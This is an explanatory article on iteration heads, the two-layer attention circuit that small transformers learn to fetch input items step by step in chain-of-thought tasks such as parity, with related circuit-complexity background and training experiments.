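# Iteration heads: how attention supports step-by-step computation such as parity in transformers

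## Transformers, chain of thought and the parity problem

An iteration head is an attention pattern that forms in some small transformers (the kind of neural network behind current large language models) when researchers train them to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation. At each step, the head fetches the next input item, and the network combines that item with the last intermediate result it wrote. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) named the pattern in *Iteration Head* and showed that training can produce it.

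Research on iteration heads aimed to explain chain of thought, the tokens a model writes between the input and the answer and then reads back as input. In an example from this work, a model that must give 8 × 8 × 3 at once answers 210, while a model that first writes 8 × 8 = 64 and then 64 × 3 = 192 gets it right. Experiments had already shown such gains in language models, and theorists had proved that intermediate tokens enlarge the class of problems a transformer can solve. Researchers knew much less about what mechanism inside the network carries out the steps, or why training a model to predict the next token should produce it.

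Large models are hard to analyze, so Cabannes and colleagues trained very small ones on very simple tasks and inspected the attention directly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had taken a similar approach in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which studied transformers of at most two layers and found "induction heads", which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Those heads formed only in models with at least two attention layers. The iteration head also spans two layers, so its name is slightly misleading. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, uses the term more loosely and describes the iteration head as a single attention head. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports heads with a similar retrieval role in Qwen and Gemma, two families of much larger language models.

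Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, recurs throughout this literature. A person can solve it for a string of any length by reading the bits in order and keeping track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. But flipping any single bit changes the answer, so a method that ignores even one position is wrong half the time on random strings.

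Claims about transformers and parity concern three easily confused questions. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) distinguish expressivity (whether any setting of the weights solves the problem) from trainability (whether training reaches such a setting), and note that trainability requires expressivity. The third question is which method a particular trained network uses, since it can answer correctly by a method other than the one a theorist had in mind.

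### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a commercial language model a token is usually a word or part of one, while in the parity experiments each bit is a token. The network stores a learned vector of d numbers for every token in its vocabulary (d = 128 in the default setup of Cabannes and colleagues) and starts by replacing each token in the sequence with its vector.

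It adds a second vector to that vector, the position encoding, which depends only on the token's position. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They built these encodings from sines and cosines of different frequencies and found that learned encodings worked about equally well. With the encoding, a 1 in third place and a 1 in fourth place enter the network as different vectors. An iteration head depends on this because it has to find an item by its position in the input, not by its value.

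Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position i, an attention head computes three further vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The query encodes what kind of position is relevant to position i, the key encodes what a position has to match against, and the value holds the content that the head will pass on. The head compares the query at i with the key at every position j and turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function:

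weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d_k)

Here d_k is the number of entries in each key vector. The weights for a given i are positive and add up to 1. The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the values, Σ_j weight(i, j) v_j. If one key matches the query far better than the others, the output is close to that position's value. If all keys match equally well, the output is the mean of the values.

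The language models discussed here also apply a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever j is greater than i. Each position can therefore attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vectors computed for the input do not change when the model adds tokens after it.

A layer can run several heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer, while Cabannes and colleagues used one in most experiments, which keeps the attention patterns easy to read.

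After attention comes the feed-forward layer, also known as the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. It handles each position separately, with the same weights everywhere, and computes max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2. No information crosses between positions at this stage, but the layer can calculate things that attention cannot. The rule for updating a parity, for instance, takes two bits s and x and returns 1 if they differ. Two hidden units are enough:

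max(0, s + x) − 2 · max(0, s + x − 1)

This gives the right answer for all four combinations of s and x. For s = x = 1, for example, it gives 2 − 2 = 0. More generally, *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, lists any Boolean function of a fixed number of bits as something a feed-forward layer can compute exactly. Its list for attention includes looking up the value at a given index, which is the operation an iteration head needs.

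Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector already present at a position instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: whatever one layer writes there remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. With enough dimensions, the vector at one position can hold several things at once, such as the identity of the current token and a bit that a head has just fetched from elsewhere. (Most transformers also rescale the vectors between layers, a step known as layer normalization. Some of the proofs are sensitive to it, but the basic mechanism is not.)

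After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again on the longer sequence.

### Iterative tasks

Cabannes and colleagues chose tasks that a simple loop solves. The loop starts from an initial state s_0, goes through the input items x_1, x_2, …, x_N in order, and updates the state once per item:

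s_t = F(s_(t-1), x_t)

The rule F is the successor function. A task is iterative, in their informal sense, if the natural way to solve it is to run such a loop and report the outcome. They used three cases.

In copying, F(s, x) = x. The new state doesn't depend on the old one, so the model only has to fetch each input. In parity, F(s, x) = s + x mod 2, and the state starts at 0. In the polynomial task, the inputs and states are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and F(s, x) = sx + 1 mod 11, with the state again starting at 0.

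The running example in what follows is the five-bit input 1 0 1 1 0. Under the three rules it produces these states:

| Step t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x_t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State, copying | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State, parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State, polynomial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The parity states are the parities of the first one, two, three, four and five bits. The last state, 1, is the answer because the string has three 1s, an odd number.

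Parity does not depend on the order of the input, whereas the polynomial task generally does, and this difference affects training. A network could also compute parity without going through the bits in order, by adding them all up and checking whether the total is odd. In the polynomial task, the input 3, 7, 2 leads through the states 1, 8 and 6, whereas 2, 7, 3 leads through 1, 8 and 3. Cabannes and colleagues picked this polynomial because its dependence on order rules out many alternative methods.

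They present each problem to the network as one sequence: a token that names the task, the N inputs, an end-of-input token, the N states and a token that marks the end. The running example takes 13 tokens. The end-of-input token also stands for the initial state s_0. Training uses complete sequences and adjusts the network's weights to predict each next token. In use, the network receives everything up to the end-of-input token and generates the states itself.

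### Fixed depth in a single pass

Suppose instead that the network must produce the answer in a single pass, as the first token after the input. A longer input adds positions and so increases the total computation, but each layer processes all positions in parallel. The number of layers between the input and the answer is fixed. For example, GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers whether its input is ten tokens long or a thousand.

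Vaswani and colleagues deliberately left recurrence out of the transformer. Earlier recurrent networks carried a state from each position to the next, so the number of sequential operations grew with the length of the text. A self-attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations. This allows much more parallel training, but the transformer has no such state.

Under this constraint, the loop for parity has to run across layers, since each layer reads what the layer below it produced. If one layer computes s_3, only the layers above it can use s_3 to compute s_4, and only layers higher still can compute s_5. At one update per layer, the network can handle at most as many bits as it has layers. *Iteration Heads*, the slides for a conference talk by Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), presents this stacking of layers as the naive solution and chain of thought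 as the better one.

The argument covers only this one way of computing parity. A network might instead combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about log_2 N rounds instead of N. It might also count all the 1s at once. Whether any such shortcut works for inputs of every length in a network of constant depth depends on how one idealises attention.

Chain of thought overcomes the limit by sending results back to the bottom of the network. Suppose the network has read the running example and has written the states 1, 1 and 0, so the most recent token is s_3 = 0. The top layer produced this token, and the network now embeds it and feeds it to the first layer like any other. Attention fetches x_4 = 1 from the input, the feed-forward layer computes 0 + 1 = 1, and the network writes 1 as s_4. A two-layer transformer applies ten layers in sequence to write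 all five states. On an input of a thousand bits it would apply two thousand, using the same weights for every state.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define chain of thought formally. They treat a transformer as a function from a string to one token. To produce a chain of thought of length f(N), one applies the function to the input, appends the resulting token to the string, and repeats this f(N) times. The length f(N) is then a resource that one can measure against the input length N, like the running time of an algorithm.

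Tokens also carry little information back to the first layer. The vector at the top of the network holds d numbers, but only the choice of one token from the vocabulary returns to the first layer. This is enough for parity, because the state is a single bit. For more complicated computations, Cabannes and colleagues see the need to give every state a token as a shortcoming of the architecture, and they think it would make more sense to keep the state inside the model.

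### Full parity and subset parity

The word "parity" covers two problems in this literature, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the other.

Full parity is the parity of all N input bits. The rule is known and every bit counts, so the question is whether a given kind of network can compute it. Cabannes and colleagues use full parity in their experiments.

In the subset parity problem, a learner sees bit strings, each labelled with the parity of the bits at a fixed but secret subset of the N positions, and has to predict the labels of new strings. For the running example, the secret subset {1, 3} gives the label 0, because the bits there are 1 and 1, while {2, 3} gives the label 1. Once the learner knows the subset, it only has to compute an ordinary parity on fewer bits. The hard part is finding the subset among 2^N candidates. A single labelled string (other than the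 all-zero string) eliminates exactly half of them, so the examples contain plenty of information. But they offer little guidance to a method that improves its guess gradually, because a guess that is wrong about even one position agrees with the labels on only half of all strings, the same as random guessing.

A proof that transformers of some type cannot compute full parity therefore shows that no choice of weights would let them do so. A proof that gradient-based training fails on subset parity can hold even if some choice of the network's weights would solve the task.

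### Hard attention, soft attention and precision

Softmax attention gives some positive weight to every position that the mask leaves open, and these small weights add up. If one position has a score of 5 and five others have a score of 0, the first gets about 97 per cent of the weight. With 999 others at 0, its share drops to about 13 per cent. To keep most of its weight on one position as the input grows, a head must widen the gap between the scores.

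Many proofs avoid this complication by assuming hard attention, in which a head reads only the position or positions with the highest score. Unique hard attention reads exactly one position and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. Average hard attention divides the weight equally among all tied positions. The softmax version that real models use is called soft attention. According to Strobl and colleagues, some researchers have argued that average hard attention realistically approximates what trained transformers do.

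The type of attention matters for parity. A unique hard attention head can retrieve one bit at a time. Soft or average hard attention can weight every position equally and return the mean of the bits, which is 3/5 in the running example. Multiplying this mean by the length N gives the number of 1s. Getting the parity from the mean is harder, because the correct answer alternates between neighbouring values (even for 2/5, odd for 3/5, even for 4/5) that are only 1/N apart.

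Precision is the number of bits the network uses to store each number. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode the whole input, and theorists generally regard such models as unrealistic. With a constant number of bits, the equal weights of 1/N round down to zero on a long enough input, and the head can no longer average over the whole string. A common compromise is log precision, in which the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so an input of a million symbols requires only a modest multiple of 20 bits per number.

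### Four classes of problems

Theorists compare constant-depth networks with Boolean circuits to describe exactly what the networks can compute. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Since each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving a problem for all input lengths takes a family of circuits, one for each length N. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuits a better standard of comparison for transformers than the classical hierarchy of grammars and automata, which suits machines that read a string one symbol at a time. Transformer layers and layers of gates are both parallel stages of computation.

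The classes below all require the number of gates to grow at most polynomially in N. They usually also require uniformity, which means that a simple procedure must be able to generate the circuit for any N. Without uniformity, one could build the answers to an unsolvable problem into the sequence of circuits.

AC0 circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, and they use NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. One constant-depth circuit for parity checks the input against a list of every string with an odd number of 1s. The list doubles with each added bit, from 16 entries for five bits to 2^49 for fifty, so the circuit grows exponentially. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compute parity.

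TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. Padding the inputs with constants turns a majority gate into a test for "at least k ones", for any k. A circuit can run all N tests in parallel. On the running example, the test for at least three ones succeeds and the test for at least four fails, so the count is exactly three. A final layer of gates checks whether the count is odd. The depth is the same for every N, so full parity is in TC0.

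NC1 allows only two inputs per gate, but its depth can grow with the logarithm of N, which is enough for a tree that combines the bits in pairs. P contains every problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and the parity loop is one of the simplest examples of such an algorithm.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example | Full parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT; AND and OR with any number of inputs | Constant | Checking that brackets balance, up to a fixed depth of nesting | Outside |
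| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Constant | Sorting; multiplying whole numbers | Inside |
| NC1 | NOT; AND and OR with two inputs | Proportional to log N | Evaluating a Boolean formula | Inside |
| P | Any of these | No limit beyond polynomial size | Deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string | Inside |

Each class contains the one above it. Only the step from AC0 to TC0 is known to be strict, and parity is one of the problems in TC0 but not in AC0. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and that NC1 is smaller than P, but nobody has proved either. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even the equality of TC0 and P remains open. Claims that a transformer cannot solve some problem in NC1 or P in a single pass therefore often rest on one of these conjectures.

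Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, showed that transformers with log precision and no intermediate steps can only solve problems in TC0. They attribute this limit to the same parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at scale. Full parity is known to be in TC0, so their bound does not rule out computing it in a single pass.

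## How an iteration head works

A chain of thought only helps if the network can find the right input item at each step. The last state is easy to find because it is the token the network has just written. The input item is further back, at a distance that depends on the length of the input. Cabannes and colleagues describe a two-layer circuit that finds this item by computing its position.

The circuit works with token positions, numbered from 0. The token that names the task has position 0, and the input item x_t has position t. If the input has N items (Cabannes and colleagues write L for N), the end-of-input token is at position N + 1 and the state s_t is at N + 1 + t. When the network is about to write s_t, the last token is s_(t-1), at position N + t. For t = 1, the last token is the end-of-input token, which stands for s_0.

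In the running example, the sequence looks like this just before the network writes s_3:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | end of input | 1 | 1 |
| Role | | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 | x_5 | s_0 | s_1 | s_2 |

The network has to get from position 8 to position 3.

### The circuit step by step

**Layer 1 attention** finds the end of the input. The query at the last position matches only the key of the end-of-input (EoI) token, so nearly all the softmax weight falls on position N + 1. The head then copies that token's position encoding to the last position. In the example, the vector at position 8 receives the encoding for position 6.

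The residual stream supplies the other position code. The vector at position 8 has held the code for 8 since the embedding step, so it now contains both codes.

**The first MLP** subtracts one position from the other:

t = (N + t) − (N + 1) + 1

In the example this is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3.

**Layer 2 attention** uses the result as a query. The query matches the key of position t, based on that position's encoding p_t, and the head retrieves the value, which is the input item x_t (here, x_3 = 1).

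The second MLP has x_t from attention and s_(t-1) from the residual stream, and it computes F(s_(t-1), x_t). For parity, with s_2 = 1 and x_3 = 1, this gives 1 + 1 mod 2 = 0. The network writes 0 at position 9, then repeats the process from there with the same weights.

| State to write | Last token and its position | Position computed | Item fetched | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 | end of input, 6 | 6 − 6 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
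| s_2 | 1, 7 | 7 − 6 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| s_3 | 1, 8 | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| s_4 | 0, 9 | 9 − 6 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| s_5 | 1, 10 | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | 0 | 1 |
| none | 1, 11 | 11 − 6 + 1 = 6 | end of input | end of sequence |

In the last row, the position computed after the fifth state is the end-of-input token's, so the head retrieves that token instead of a bit. The second MLP can use it as the signal to stop, although a trained network might detect the end in some other way.

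In the first row, the layer 1 head attends to its own position, which the causal mask allows. At the input positions, the mask hides the end-of-input token, so the layer 1 head has no match and returns a mixture of the values at the unmasked positions. This mixture is harmless as long as the layer 2 keys and values use only the position and the bit.

### Attention does not depend on the successor function

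The rule F is applied only at the last step. Cabannes and colleagues stress that the two attention layers deliver x_t and s_(t-1) whatever F is. Copying, parity and the polynomial task can therefore share everything up to the second MLP. If a trained network has this structure, retraining only the second MLP should switch it from one task to another. Cabannes and colleagues went on to test this.

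The required size of the second MLP depends on F. When the states and inputs come from a finite list, one hidden unit for each combination of state and input is enough. If [s] and [x] are signals that equal 1 when a particular state and a particular input are present, and 0 otherwise, then max(0, [s] + [x] − 1) equals 1 only when both are present. Parity has four combinations and the polynomial task has 11 × 11 = 121. For the general case, Cabannes and colleagues appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a sufficiently large feed-forward layer can approximate any continuous function, but not that a layer of practical size is enough.

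Parity needs the MLP, because attention followed by a linear readout cannot compute it from s and x. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) explains that a linear map applied to the sum of two vectors gives the sum of the two separate results, so it cannot produce something new for the combination. Suppose the lead of answer 1 over answer 0 were a(s) + b(x), with one contribution from each bit. Then the leads for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have the same total as the leads for (0, 1) and (1, 0), because both totals contain the same four terms. But parity requires the first two leads to be negative and the last two to be positive, so the totals cannot be equal. A linear readout is enough for copying, which needs only b(x).

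### How one vector holds several items

The circuit stores several pieces of information in each vector. Before the second MLP runs, the vector at position 8 holds the last state, its own position, the position of the end-of-input token, the current step number and the item that the head has just fetched. The network adds these together, but later layers still have to read each one separately.

Cabannes and colleagues point out that a network with learned embeddings and enough dimensions can use different parts of the space for tokens and positions, as if it had concatenated the two vectors. A matrix can then extract one part without the other. For example, the layer 1 key needs only the token part ("end of input"), while the value needs only the position part (6).

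The parts can share coordinates. Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory that stores pairs of vectors. The matrix is a sum of terms v uᵀ, one for each pair of an input vector u and an output vector v. Multiplying the matrix by u returns v plus interference from the other pairs, which is small if the input vectors are nearly orthogonal. Random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have dot products of magnitude about 1/√d, or about 0.09 for d = 128. When the input is a sum of vectors, the matrix can therefore respond to one of them while the rest contribute only noise.

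The network also has to keep track of where each item came from. The subtraction 8 − 6 is different from 6 − 8, so the code for the end of the input must arrive in a form that later layers can tell apart from the code for the current position. The value and output matrices of the attention layer can do this by moving what they copy into another part of the space. Bietti and colleagues call this remapping, and note that even a random matrix will do, since in high dimensions it sends a vector to a new one that is nearly orthogonal to the original. The fetched bit x_t needs the same treatment. In the copying task, a last state of 1 with an input of 0 must give 0, while a last state of 0 with an input of 1 must give 1. (For parity and the polynomial sx + 1, swapping s and x makes no difference.)

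### Position subtraction

Subtracting two positions is harder for the network than subtracting two numbers, because it has only a learned vector for each position, and nothing in the architecture forces the vectors for 7 and 8 to be related. The first MLP and the layer 2 query and key matrices together have to turn every pair (N + 1, N + t) into a query that matches the key of position t. For inputs of up to 32 items, the maximum in the default setup of Cabannes and colleagues, there are 528 such pairs. Position 1 is the correct match for 32 of them, one for each input length, and position 32 for only one.

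Cabannes and colleagues consider this relatively easy in a high-dimensional space, where many arrangements of weights will align the vectors. They argue that in few dimensions it works only if the vectors form special geometric patterns, which their networks struggled to learn.

A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, illustrates how much the dimension matters. It uses 64 positions, close to the 67 tokens of the longest sequences in the default setup. Each position has a code of length 1, and the score between a query and a key is β times the dot product of their codes. The scale β must be large enough for the head to put 99 per cent of its weight on the right position.

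If the 64 codes are orthogonal, which takes at least 64 dimensions, the right position scores β and the other 63 score 0. The condition is

exp(β) / (exp(β) + 63) = 0.99, so β = ln(99 × 63) ≈ 8.7

Now place the 64 codes at equal distances around a circle, which takes only two dimensions. Neighbouring codes are 5.6 degrees apart, and their dot product is cos(2π/64) ≈ 0.995. Nearly all the misplaced weight goes to the two neighbours, so the condition becomes

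2 · exp(−β(1 − cos(2π/64))) = 1/99, so β = ln(198) / 0.0048 ≈ 1,100

At a scale of 8.7, the circle would put only about 11 per cent of the attention weight on the right position. At any scale, an error of just half a step (2.8 degrees) in the subtraction makes the query score equally on the right position and its neighbour.

| Codes for 64 positions | Dimensions | Scale β for 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
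| Orthogonal | 64 | 8.7 |
| Random | 128 | about 9 |
| Two circles, with 1 and 8 turns over the 64 positions | 4 | about 41 |
| One circle | 2 | about 1,100 |

The third row shows how much a good pattern can help. The slow circle gives the approximate position and the fast circle separates neighbours, like the hour and minute hands of a clock. Vaswani and colleagues used the same idea in their position encodings, which are sines and cosines of different frequencies.

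A different pattern needs just two dimensions and makes the subtraction trivial. Give position j the key (j, j²), and let the query for step t be (2t, −1). Their dot product is

2tj − j² = t² − (j − t)²

which is largest at j = t. For t = 3, positions 1 to 6 score 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0. The query is a linear function of t, and t is a linear function of the two positions, so this version doesn't need the first MLP at all. But the right position leads its neighbours by only 1 while its own score grows as t², reaching 1,024 at t = 32. The network would have to represent large numbers precisely. A low dimension therefore does not rule out an iteration head. It leaves fewer arrangements of weights that work, and training has to find one of them.

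The relevant dimension here is that of the layer 2 queries and keys. A network with one head per layer can give that head all 128 dimensions. Most transformers divide the dimensions among their heads, and with eight heads each would get 16, too few for 64 orthogonal codes. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) identified this as a general limit on what attention can express and proposed giving each head as many dimensions as the input has positions. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reported that transformers of various sizes could not solve a regression task unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the data. That task is only partly comparable to iteration heads, because its data were intrinsically high-dimensional, whereas positions lie on a line and, as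 the last two patterns show, compress well.

Length is probably a more serious restriction. If each position has its own learned vector, training on inputs of up to 32 items leaves the vectors for later positions untrained, so the subtraction won't work on much longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) makes a broader version of this point. It defines RASP-L, a small programming language intended to cover the programs that transformers learn easily and apply to new lengths. RASP-L lets a program compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but forbids other arithmetic on positions. The paper's reason is that position vectors that support such arithmetic at length 20 may not support it at length 50. By that standard, a network may learn position subtraction for the lengths it has seen without learning it in general.

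### Other layouts

The two-layer circuit is specific to one layout, in which inputs of varying length are followed by a marker and then one token per state. Changing the layout can make part of the circuit unnecessary or break it.

**Inputs of fixed length.** If every input has five items, the end-of-input token is always at position 6, so the network doesn't need to search for it. The next item to process is always five places before the latest token, so a single attention layer can store the pairs directly (6 with 1, 7 with 2, 8 with 3 and so on). Bietti and colleagues write out the weights of a head that looks one position back as a sum of matrices that each link a position to the one before it. The same construction works for looking five positions back. Such a head fetches the right item, but it lacks the first half of the circuit and would fail on an input of six items. The distance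 from s_(t-1) back to x_t is always N, so the network needs to locate the end of the input only when N varies.

**States written beside their inputs.** Suppose each state follows its input, as in x_1, s_1, x_2, s_2 and so on. The running example becomes 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1. When s_t is due, the last token is x_t and the previous state, s_(t-1), is one place before it. The head can therefore use a constant offset of one at any length, without searching for a marker or doing a subtraction. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses nearness in a related way, combining written states with a recency bias, which favours nearby positions. This steers transformers towards step-by-step solutions that carry over to longer inputs. However, the interleaved layout removes the search only if someone supplies the inputs in that form. A model that receives the whole input first and repeats each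 item before updating the state still has to find each item to repeat it.

**Labelled inputs.** Another way to avoid subtraction is to put a distinct label before each bit, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* does for parity. The running example becomes a 1 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0. The chain of thought names the label of each 1 in turn and records the parity so far, with + for even and − for odd. This gives + a − c + d −, where the last sign is the answer, odd. The network can find its place in the input by matching a label, whereas an iteration head uses positions.

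The formula for t assumes that the context contains only one problem, with its input starting at position 1 and a single end-of-input token. If the sequence already contains a solved problem, the layer 1 query matches two markers and retrieves a blend of their positions. Even with the right marker, the subtraction gives only the step number, and the network still has to add the position where the current input starts. Large language models normally train on contexts that pack many documents together, so a similar mechanism in such a model would have to handle both complications.

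**A state too large for one token.** The circuit relies on finding the whole of s_(t-1) in the last token. Parity needs two state tokens and the polynomial task eleven. A running count of the 1s in an input of up to 999 bits has a thousand possible values, so it needs either a thousand tokens or several tokens per state. With three digits per state, the last digit of s_(t-1) is at position N + 1 + 3(t − 1), and the number of the step is

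t = (position − (N + 1)) / 3 + 1

The network now has to divide as well as subtract. It must also fetch the same x_t for each of the three digits it writes, keep track of which digit comes next, and collect the other digits of the previous state from earlier positions. A transformer could do all this, but the circuit as described doesn't. More generally, a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most log_2 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits from one step to the next, and tokens can't exactly represent a state that can take any real value.

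For ordinary text, Cabannes and colleagues speculate that early layers could condense a whole sentence into x_t and the reasoning so far into s_(t-1), and that later layers could translate the new state back into words. Their experiments do not test this.

### Induction heads and other relatives

As in an induction head, the first attention layer of an iteration head prepares information for the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the induction circuit with the sequence A B C A B, which the model should continue with C. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also records that the previous token was B. In the second layer, the induction head at the final B uses that record to find the C and copy it.

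In the induction circuit, the previous-token head in the first layer changes the second layer's keys. An analysis by Redwood Research in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that the second layer's matching depended mostly on this link. In an iteration head, the first layer changes the query instead, by copying the position of the end-of-input token to the last position to help determine where the second layer attends. An induction head attends by content, to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, while the second layer of an iteration head attends by position, regardless of whether the item there is a 0 or a 1.

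The running example shows why an induction head cannot replace the iteration head. At position 8 the last token is 1. Earlier 1s are at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, and the tokens after them are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so an induction head would return an even mixture of both bits.

| Head | Where it attends | From position 8 in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Current-token head | Its own position | 8 (s_2) |
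| Previous-token head | One position back | 7 (s_1) |
| Induction head | Positions just after earlier copies of the current token | 2, 4, 5 and 8 |
| Iteration head, layer 1 | The end-of-input token | 6 |
| Iteration head, layer 2 | The input item due at this step | 3 (x_3) |

The same difference appears in copying experiments. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* trained transformers to copy sequences in which no token occurred twice. An induction head can do this because each token has only one successor, and models trained on lengths up to 40 copied sequences of length 50 perfectly. Models trained on sequences of only two different tokens failed to generalize to longer inputs. This second task is essentially the binary copying task of Cabannes and colleagues, where the network has to use position to keep track of its place. The results are consistent with the view that position arithmetic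 transfers poorly to new lengths, but the experiment measured only the models' output, so it does not show which heads they used.

An iteration head attends to the input item whose turn it is to be processed. In the running example, the item needed at position 8 to compute s_3 is five positions back. A head that literally attends to "the current position" is a current-token head, and at position 8 it would return s_2, which the residual stream already supplies. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which sorts the heads of a small language model by behaviour, has a separate class for current-token heads.

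*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the layer 1 head a "mover head" and reserves "iteration head" for layer 2. It also describes the iteration head as inferring the next state from the current state and the input. In the circuit of Cabannes and colleagues, however, attention only fetches the input, and the second MLP computes the next state. This distinction matters when studying larger models, because a head that retrieves items in order is evidence only of the fetching step.

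The standard tests for attention heads would probably also miss an iteration head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) scores previous-token heads by their average attention from each position to the one before, and induction heads by their attention to the token after an earlier copy, using random sequences that repeat. An iteration head would not be expected to score highly on either test, and random text lacks the end-of-input token that its first layer locates. Even a head that passes such a test may do more than its name suggests. When Redwood Research replaced an induction head's attention with an idealised version of the pattern, it recovered only about 65 per cent of the head's contribution to the model's predictions, compared with 99 per cent for a previous-token head.

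## What small transformers learn in practice

In theory, a two-layer transformer with the right weights can solve any iterative task by fetching one input item per step. In the paper that introduced iteration heads, Cabannes and colleagues investigated whether training finds such weights. They released it in June 2024 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They expected the circuit to appear because it is efficient and needs few parts, but they also expected variations, since a transformer can perform the same operations in several ways. Both the circuit and variations on it were common in their results.

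### The training setup

The default network had two layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 128 dimensions. It learned its token and position vectors during training. For every input length from 1 to 32, Cabannes and colleagues generated 1,024 random inputs for training and another 1,024 for testing. They trained the network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and 256 sequences per update.

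The paper gives a total of 16,384 sequences in the dataset, which does not fit this description, because 32 lengths with 1,024 sequences each make 32,768. The stated total would be right for 16 lengths with 1,024 sequences each, or for 32 lengths with 512 each. Anyone replicating the experiment exactly would have to find the correct size in the public code, because it determines whether an epoch had 64 updates or 128. The discrepancy does not affect comparisons between networks trained on the same data.

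For short binary inputs, the training and test sets overlap heavily. Only 32 strings of five bits exist, so 1,024 random draws will include practically all of them. About 63 per cent of the ten-bit test strings should also occur in the training set, but only about 0.1 per cent of the twenty-bit ones. These percentages are simple probability estimates, as the paper notes only that the overlap shrinks exponentially with length. A network could therefore memorise the answers for short inputs, but not for inputs of 20 or 30 bits. The training and test inputs covered the same lengths, up to 32 items, so the main experiments don't show how the networks handle longer inputs.

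The networks trained on parity learned short inputs first. Their accuracy on longer inputs rose in steps, with plateaus between them. Other researchers had found the same pattern in different learning problems. With plain gradient descent, small batches and high learning rates gave better results after 100 epochs, despite the risk of sudden spikes in the training error. Cabannes and colleagues left a detailed study of these dynamics to others.

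### Evidence for the circuit

The first evidence comes from attention maps, which are grids of softmax weights with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. Cabannes and colleagues show the two lookups of an iteration head in the maps of a parity network for a 29-bit input, where the end-of-input token is at position 30. In the first layer, every row from 30 onwards has its weight in column 30, forming a vertical line. In the second layer, the weight moves one column to the right with each row, so position 30 attends to position 1, position 31 to position 2, and so on.

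For inputs of a given length, the attention maps hardly changed with the values of the bits, and their standard deviation over all the data was negligible. We would expect this of a head that attends by position. A network could also compute parity by attending to each 1 in turn and skipping the 0s, which never change the state, but its attention would then depend heavily on the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes the learned pattern as effectively unique hard attention that moves through the input, which is close to how the idealised heads in many proofs behave.

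Attention maps show which positions a head attends to, but not whether the network's output depends on them. Small weights on other positions might also carry useful information. Cabannes and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity and measures the effect on its output. When they imposed the ideal attention maps by setting all other attention weights to zero, accuracy remained perfect. When they removed the first head's attention to the end-of-input token, or the second head's attention to the item due for processing, accuracy fell to near chance.

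The result with the ideal maps is more informative than the deletion result. Deleting a head's main target gives the later layers an input unlike any in training, which can cause errors by itself. The ideal-map result avoids this problem because accuracy was perfect with only the two lookups left in place, so the network needed nothing else from attention.

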